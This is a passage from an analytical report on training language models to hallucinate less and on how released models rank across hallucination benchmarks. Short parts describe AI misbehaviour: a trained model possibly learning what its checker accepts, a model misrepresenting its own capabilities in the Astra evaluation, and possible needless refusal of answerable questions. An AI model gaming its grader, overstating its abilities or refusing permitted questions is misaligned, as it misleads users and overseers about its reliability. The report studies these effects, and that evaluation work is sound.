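| DPO | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% |

DPO lowered errors in long answers by 7.5 points but had almost no effect on short ones. The reward for the share of supported claims lowered errors by 19.3 points in long answers and 6.5 points in short ones. Only Binary RAR lowered errors by similar amounts in both formats, by 28.5 points in long answers and 26.8 points in short ones.

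The weak result from rewarding the share of supported claims did not recur with the larger Qwen3-8B, whose error rate fell by 21.3 points on long answers and 18.3 points on short ones. A difference between two models of the same family is not enough to show that this kind of reward generally fails to carry over to short answers.

Binary RAR may have an advantage because "I don't know" contradicts no document and so earns the full reward. A reward for the share of supported claims has no obvious value for an answer that makes no claims. The formula used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would give such an answer nothing for precision, so a guess with any chance of being right would score better. But Qwen3-8B evidently learned to abstain under the claim-based reward too, since its wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 43.6% while its accuracy when forced to guess hardly changed.

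The improvement from binary RAR came from the models choosing when to answer, not from new knowledge. When Qwen3-4B had to give its best guess, its accuracy on PopQA was 16.4% both before and after training, and its accuracy on GPQA fell from 44.2% to 42.6%. Before training, Qwen3-8B attempted almost every GPQA question and got 49.4% of them right. After training, it abstained on 27.5% of the questions and got 60.9% of the rest right. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy on the questions it answered at about 49%.

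### When the prompt no longer mentions "I don't know"

All these short-answer tests of Binary RAR included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and such an instruction can greatly affect results. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained a model with the instruction in half of the prompts. When they removed it from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

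This is the clearest failure to carry over in these studies, because the questions were of a familiar kind and only the instruction had changed. One possible explanation is that GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. If the model never refuses without a reminder that refusing is allowed, the reward for refusing has no effect on those prompts.

By contrast, a change of subject can matter little when the instruction is present. The models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems and then refused unanswerable factual questions too. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, all the unanswerable training questions were mathematical, yet Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on Self-Aware, a more general set of unanswerable questions, rose from 53.9% to 96.5%. Neither result shows how often the models would needlessly refuse answerable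 factual questions.

Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. This is sensible advice for a product, but a hallucination rate measured on a benchmark with the instruction may be a poor guide to how the model behaves without it.

### From documents to memory

*From Refuse to Richness* includes an unusually direct comparison between answering from a document and answering from memory. Wang and colleagues asked models for the FActScore biographies both with and without a document about the person. Half of their training prompts came with documents and half did not. The table gives the share of answers with no unsupported sentence before and after training with the strict reward, averaged over two judges:

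| Test | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek model (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, with a document | 44% → 81% | 37% → 76% |
| Biographies, with a document | 15% → 50% | 23% → 72% |
| LongFact, from memory | 17% → 33% | 22% → 44% |
| Biographies, from memory | 10% → 1% | 0% → 6% |

Both models improved greatly at writing biographies from a document, but neither improved as much at writing them from memory. None of the five rewards raised Qwen's share above 1% on biographies from memory. The reward that combined strict support with detail and relevance raised the DeepSeek model's share to 16% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and 41% with GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's answers had only about three to five factual sentences.

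Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' limited knowledge of these people. This is partly convincing, since no reward can supply a birth date that the model never learned. But a model could still answer that it has little information about Ilse Marant, and that answer would contain no unsupported sentences.

The training may have prevented this because it gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to check meaningfully, which would include most plain refusals. In the same group's 2025 study, the short-answer reward gave credit for refusals, and Qwen3-4B's refusals probably account for much of its rise in error-free FActScore answers. Whether gains carry over to questions beyond a model's knowledge may therefore depend on whether training left the model free to refuse.

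The strict reward also did badly on CL-bench, which tests learning from material in the prompt. The DeepSeek model's score fell from 0.064 to 0.017, a much larger relative loss than Qwen's. The mixture of support, checklist coverage and relevance raised the DeepSeek model's score to 0.095. This gain may not show transfer to a new kind of task, because CL-bench also scores answers with checklists and the model may have benefited from practice at covering many separate points.

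### From descriptions of images to yes-or-no questions

Image models are a further test because their benchmarks use very different formats. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares RLAIF-V with OmniLMM-12B, the model it started from. RLAIF-V's training uses AI-generated instead of human feedback and targets errors in the model's own responses. The paper also introduces FINER-Tuning, which uses DPO to teach a model to notice false details in the user's question.

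The table shows how each method changed the results of its own starting model. On HaloQuest and MMHal-Bench the model writes free-form answers, while on the other benchmarks it mostly judges whether something is true of an image.

| Benchmark | RLAIF-V (from OmniLMM-12B) | FINER-Tuning (from InternVL-3.5-14B) |
|---|---|---|
| HaloQuest, score | +22.5 | +6.0 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | −5.0 | −1.0 |
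| DASH, accuracy | −2.7 | +5.5 |
| HallusionBench, accuracy | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| RePOPE, accuracy | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| POPE, accuracy | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| AMBER, accuracy | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| CRPE, accuracy | +0.5 | +1.8 |

RLAIF-V made a large gain on HaloQuest, but the gain did not carry over to judging statements about images, where the model was slightly worse on four benchmarks and slightly better on two. The MMHal-Bench result is less certain than it looks because that benchmark has only 96 questions, so five percentage points correspond to about five answers.

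FINER-Tuning improved every score in the table, but by much less than on the two FINER benchmarks, which match its training. Those benchmarks use multiple-choice questions about several details at once. For example, if an image shows a cat and a door frame, the model may have to reject the suggestion that it shows a cat and a pillar. It gets credit only if it also correctly answers the version with the true details. On one of the benchmarks, InternVL-3.5-14B's score on questions about several relations between objects rose from 47.0% to 71.2%. The model had much less room to improve on POPE, where it already scored 89.5%.

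Xiao and colleagues argue that RLAIF-V's low scores on their own benchmarks show that earlier ways of reducing hallucination do not carry over directly. But they compare it with stronger models such as InternVL and do not report OmniLMM's scores, so RLAIF-V may have improved on OmniLMM and still scored poorly.

A better test comes from their experiment with single question types. They trained InternVL-3.5-8B on one type at a time, with the same amount of data, and tested it on all four. The figures are changes in percentage points:

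| Trained on | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects | +4.6 | +4.5 | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Several attributes | −2.9 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| Several relations | −5.0 | +1.1 | +16.9 | −1.4 |
| "What" questions | +1.7 | +3.4 | +5.2 | +21.0 |
| All four types | +2.3 | +6.4 | +14.3 | +10.6 |

Training on objects improved all four types almost equally. Training on relations produced a large gain on relations, almost none on attributes, and losses on the other two types. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to reject false details. That fits most of the results, but three of the twelve changes on untrained types were negative. Training on a mix of the types produced no losses.

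### Why a gain may shrink

A model may have learned the format of its training answers. In another experiment by Xiao and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on questions whose correct answer always began with "No" cut InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy on RePOPE from 91.5% to 69.1%. When the training data also included questions with the answer "Yes", accuracy was 92.2%. The model trained only on "No" had probably learned to say "No" as much as it had learned to look for errors.

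Alternatively, the model may have learned to abstain on one type of question instead of judging whether it knows the answer. With retrieved documents, R-Tuning lowered Llama's wrong answers on CRAG overall from 43.5% to 33.1%. But Wei and colleagues found that wrong answers rose from 39.8% to 43.7% on CRAG questions that compare two things, such as which is larger. The R-Tuning model abstained on 18.5% of all CRAG questions but only 5.8% of the comparisons. TruthRL lowered wrong answers on comparisons to 16.5%.

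The model may also have learned what its checker tends to accept. The risk is lower for short questions with a known answer. When Wei and colleagues had three different language models mark the CRAG answers, TruthRL's rate of wrong answers ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%, compared with 42.9% to 45.3% before training. Checkers are more likely to disagree about long answers, as the two judges did about the DeepSeek model's biographies.

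These causes can occur together. A model trained on biographies might learn a cautious style that its checker happens to score highly, and use that style only when asked for a biography.

### A test that would separate the causes

Researchers could start by asking about the same facts in several formats. After training a model only on biographies, they could ask it for a biography of Marant, when she was born, and whether she was born in 1871. The model's knowledge of Marant is the same each time, so a gain that appears only in biographies would suggest that the model learned something specific to that format. The test should also include a different type of task, such as answering from a supplied document, and prompts with and without permission to say "I don't know".

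A second checker should use a different language model and different evidence from the training checker. For long answers, people could check a sample of claims against sources that the training checker did not use.

The models should also be compared at the same abstention rate. On Natural Questions, the TruthRL version of Qwen attempted 48.5% of questions and got 48% of those right, while the untrained model attempted 88% and got 32% of those right. A fair test would keep only the 48.5% of questions on which the untrained model is most confident, measured, for example, by how often it gives the same answer in ten attempts. If 45% of those answers were right, training would have added little beyond what this simple filter achieves. If only 32% were right, the whole improvement would come from training.

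Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one is a serious alternative to training. Wei and colleagues tried this on CRAG with a Llama model that had not had the additional training, and found that larger samples gave more right answers, more abstentions and fewer wrong answers.

For long answers, the equivalent is to compare models at equal coverage. Researchers could ask both models for the same number of facts, or vary the requested length until both cover the same share of a checklist, and then count the unsupported claims.

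Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| What the model learned | Same facts in a new format | A different checker | Equal coverage and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A format | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains in the trained format |
| To abstain on one type of question | Gain disappears on other types | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| The checker's taste | Gain may remain with the old checker | Gain mostly disappears | Gain may remain with the old checker |
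| Which of its claims to trust | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

Testing whether a gain shrinks on a new benchmark takes many questions because it compares two improvements, each of which is already a difference between two error rates. Suppose training lowers the error rate from 40% to 20% on the familiar benchmark and from 40% to 25% on the new one. If the checker is perfect and the answers are independent, having an 80% chance of detecting that five-point difference in gains takes about 2,600 answers from each model on each benchmark. Using the same questions before and after training can reduce this number, but a set like Biography, with 183 prompts, would still be too small to show reliably that a gain had shrunk by a quarter.

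## Do released models that do well on one hallucination benchmark do well on others?

Released models often rank differently on different hallucination benchmarks, although too few models have been scored on the same benchmarks for a firm answer. These comparisons cannot show the effect of a factuality penalty, because developers rarely publish the rewards they train with and the models also differ in size, training data and access to search. A low hallucination rate on two benchmarks might come from a penalty, greater knowledge or an instruction in the system prompt.

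### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI described in 2023 how it taught GPT-4's reward models to prefer answers without hallucinations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the safety and testing of its flagship model, is vaguer. It credits better alignment to changes in areas ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Its section on data and training says that reasoning models learn to recognise their mistakes, but gives no reward formula and does not mention a penalty for false claims.

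A new version of a model can also abstain less often than the previous one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, giving more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, so if that score is right answers minus wrong ones, wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones. Anthropic also describes hallucination as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Neither statement shows whether the company changed a hallucination penalty.

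### HalluHard

Some older tests have become too easy for leading models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, and that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact can be as low as about 1% even without search. They therefore assembled 950 harder opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

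Each conversation has three turns, with a second language model asking the two follow-up questions. Every prompt tells the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims. For questions outside programming, a checker examines up to five claims from each answer. It looks for the cited source and can read the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one claim cites the SimpleQA paper as evidence that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because it requires the benchmark's answers to stay the same over time.

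The hallucination rate is the share of these claims that fail. For programming, Fan and colleagues instead count whole answers, which fail if they install, import or call something that does not exist. The benchmark's average therefore combines per-claim and per-answer rates.

Two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims to test the checker. Its judgements matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right, and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. SAFE, which reads only search extracts, matched them 94.0% and 81.8% of the time. Reading the full text seems to help, but all the claims came from ten answers to research questions, so the test gives little evidence of how well the checker works in law or medicine.

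These are the hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without search:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
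| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 did better on average than Opus 4.5 without search but worse with it, so the ranking of models on a single benchmark can reverse when they can use a tool.

On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong or invented source from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that their source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, but this remained the larger problem. GPT-5.2's rate of source errors fell to a similar level, 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two models differed in support because Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources while GPT found more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open. Opus 4.5's advantage may partly come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

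A true statement counts as hallucinated if the model attaches the wrong paper to it, so the 84% rate without search is not the share of Opus 4.5's statements about research that were false. Citing papers from memory also creates errors that an answer without citations would avoid.

The gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 also depends heavily on the reasoning setting, which may differ in other benchmarks. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 33.5% at the default reasoning effort and 25.7% at the highest, while Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

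### Comparing the same models on several tests

Seven models have scores on at least two of four tests. AA-Omniscience uses short factual questions and divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly. The scores for the first three models date from November 2025. The 2026 scores are second-hand, from a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*.

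The third test, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* (updated in August 2026), uses 204 questions about a metric that does not appear in a long document, to see whether the model invents evidence for it. The fourth is OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.2 and its predecessors, for which Aigazine reports the share of incorrect claims.

| Model | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard without search (February 2026) | HALC-Bench, wrong answers | OpenAI's test, incorrect claims |
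|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 79.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 81% | 64.8% | – | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 61.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | 53.8% | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | – | 18.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | – | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | – | 1.9% | – |

The three models with scores on both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard come in exactly opposite orders, a rank correlation of −1. But the denominators differ. HalluHard divides by the claims a model chose to make, which is closer to dividing AA-Omniscience's wrong answers by the questions a model attempted. Leaving aside partly correct answers, that changes the comparison:

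| Model | AA-Omniscience, right | AA-Omniscience, wrong, of attempted questions | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 43% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 56% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 58% | 79.5% |

The orders now match, and the correlation is +1. But with only three models, the orders would match by chance one time in six, and GPT-5 and Haiku are almost level on AA-Omniscience by this measure. Still, abstention plausibly explains the reversal. Haiku abstained on roughly 60% of AA-Omniscience questions, which kept its headline rate low. Models have less opportunity to abstain on HalluHard because it requires detailed answers with citations. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more when given short questions instead.

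It would take about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between two benchmarks. Even a clear correlation would not show that both tests measure the same caution, because differences in the models' knowledge alone could produce it. More capable models generally did better on HalluHard, where the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. A stricter comparison would use models with similar knowledge.

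### Missing facts and obscure facts

AA-Omniscience and HALC-Bench also rank their three shared models differently, with a correlation of −0.5. Opus 4.8 has the lowest hallucination rate of the three on AA-Omniscience but made about 38 errors on HALC-Bench, compared with about four for GPT-5.5. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Fable 5's perfect score is harder to compare because Dilmegani ran that model as an agent.

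A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests one reason for the disagreement. They asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models usually identified the invented items as fake and abstained, but they guessed more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items, unlike invented ones, leave traces in the training data that make a guess look worthwhile.

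A model may be better at detecting that a document lacks a figure than at recognising the limits of its own memory. GPT-5.5's scores fit that explanation, but Opus 4.8's do not. Opus 4.8 did much better than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience and much worse on HALC-Bench. Long documents may be a particular weakness of Opus 4.8.

False premises are another separate problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports how often models responded honestly to questions based on a false premise: 80.0% of the time for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and only 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku readily abstained on AA-Omniscience but was evidently less ready to correct a user.

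HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese and scored them separately for factual accuracy and for faithfulness to the context or instructions. GPT-5 with reasoning ranked first overall, even though its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 81%. Most models did better on faithfulness than on factual accuracy. Spark 4.0 Ultra, in last place, scored 19 for factual accuracy and 64 for faithfulness, while Llama 3.3 70B, one place above it, scored 33 and 56.

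The ranking itself could produce the apparent trade-off in that pair, because models with similar totals must score lower on one part if they score higher on the other. Finding out whether the two abilities are correlated would require the scores of all 37 models.

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a reference model of a small world. The leading models had similar hallucination rates on its 12 hardest settings, where the seven lowest averages ranged from 15.5% to 20.0%. The much older o3 had the lowest average, while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8%, both with reasoning. Each model's rate varied far more between settings. GPT-5.5's ranged from 0% to 37.5%, so a different choice of settings could easily have changed the ranking.

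### The lowest rates on AA-Omniscience

By November 2026, some models had far lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience than any of those above. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of questions correctly.

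Together with the published net scores (right answers minus wrong ones), these figures are enough to work out roughly how the three models behaved:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | less than 50% | 2–4% | 4% |

The estimate for Argon assumes that its net score is at most 46, the third-best on the list. If so, Argon did not fully answer about half the questions or more. Carbon's share of right answers was about 9 points lower than Fable 5.1's, but its share of wrong answers was about 17 points lower, which is a good trade-off for most users.

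A reward for abstention would be expected to produce a fall like the one from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4, but the scores cannot show whether Google used one. A low hallucination rate on short questions also does not establish that these models make fewer false claims in long answers.

A low hallucination rate can also come from a model that knows very little. In an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic led the overall index because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did mainly because of their models' accuracy.

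Models rank consistently within AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, which makes it unlikely that many developers gained an advantage by training on the public questions. The correlation doesn't show whether models that do well on AA-Omniscience also do well on other benchmarks, because both sets contain the same kind of question.

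### Developers' claims and outside tests

Developers usually report that each new model hallucinates less, and a higher hallucination rate on an outside test doesn't necessarily contradict them. AA-Omniscience's rate is the share of questions a model doesn't answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 86% for GPT-5.5, but accuracy rose from 39% to 57% (the 57% is from Artificial Analysis in April 2026). Wrong answers therefore fell from about 49% of all questions to 37%, and from 56% of attempted questions to 39%. GPT-5.5 was more reliable when it answered, but it still guessed on most of the questions it could not get right.

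The claim in the Hacker News discussion's title that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2 is based on hallucination rates of 86% and 28%. GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily give three times as many wrong answers. If GLM-5.2 had answered 30% of questions correctly, it would have been wrong on about 20% of all questions, a little more than half of GPT-5.5's 37%.

GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking on both OpenAI's test and HalluHard. The rate of incorrect claims on OpenAI's test fell by 27% in relative terms, and the HalluHard rate fell by 17%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates were very different, at 0.8% on OpenAI's test and 53.8% on HalluHard. OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, whereas HalluHard uses obscure subjects and requires a source for each claim. A lawyer or a doctor couldn't use either figure to work out how often the model is wrong in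 their own work.

The error rate also depends on whether claims or whole answers are counted. In the same OpenAI test, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (CCStartup, 2025) reports an earlier OpenAI comparison in which GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time and GPT-4o 12.9%. Comparing that 9.6% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would greatly exaggerate the progress between them, because GPT-5 Thinking scored 1.1% in the later test.

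Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, a default model in ChatGPT, makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. If OpenAI counted hallucinated claims instead of calculating their share of all claims, shorter answers would also lower the number. The AA-Omniscience score for GPT-5.5 doesn't resolve these uncertainties, because it isn't identified as a score for the Instant version.

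OpenAI also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Testing on such conversations can favour a new model. Suppose two models each make errors on 20% of prompts, independently of each other. If researchers keep only the prompts on which the old model failed, the new model will fail on about 20% of them and appear to make 80% fewer errors, although it is no better overall. The advantage would be smaller if users had flagged answers from many different models.

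Anthropic reports several measures instead of one rate. CCStartup (2026) lists four for Claude Opus 4.7: factual hallucination, invented content about files or tools, honesty about false premises, and honesty under pressure on the MASK benchmark. Separate figures are more useful than an average because such measures can diverge widely, as they do for Haiku.

Developers also have an interest in which tests they publish. Google created a factuality benchmark called FACTS, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that a Google model leads it. The scores may still be right, but a similar result on a benchmark Google didn't create would be stronger evidence.

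### The disputed figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no figures for other companies' models on this test.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the numbers changed after publication. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's with the original figures and 79% lower with the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate.

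Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card does not even give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point with 1,000 items and about four percentage points with 100.

The benchmark may measure false claims about the model's own abilities rather than invented facts about the world. OpenAI lists it among its alignment tests, next to tests of whether the model stays within its permitted limits. In the announcement, OpenAI also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims about what the model can do, and reports that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. The benchmark's rates, 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra, differ by a similar factor of 2.9. If these are the same test, the 4.2% is how often Astra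 claims abilities or tools it does not have, and it should not be compared with a rate from AA-Omniscience or HalluHard.
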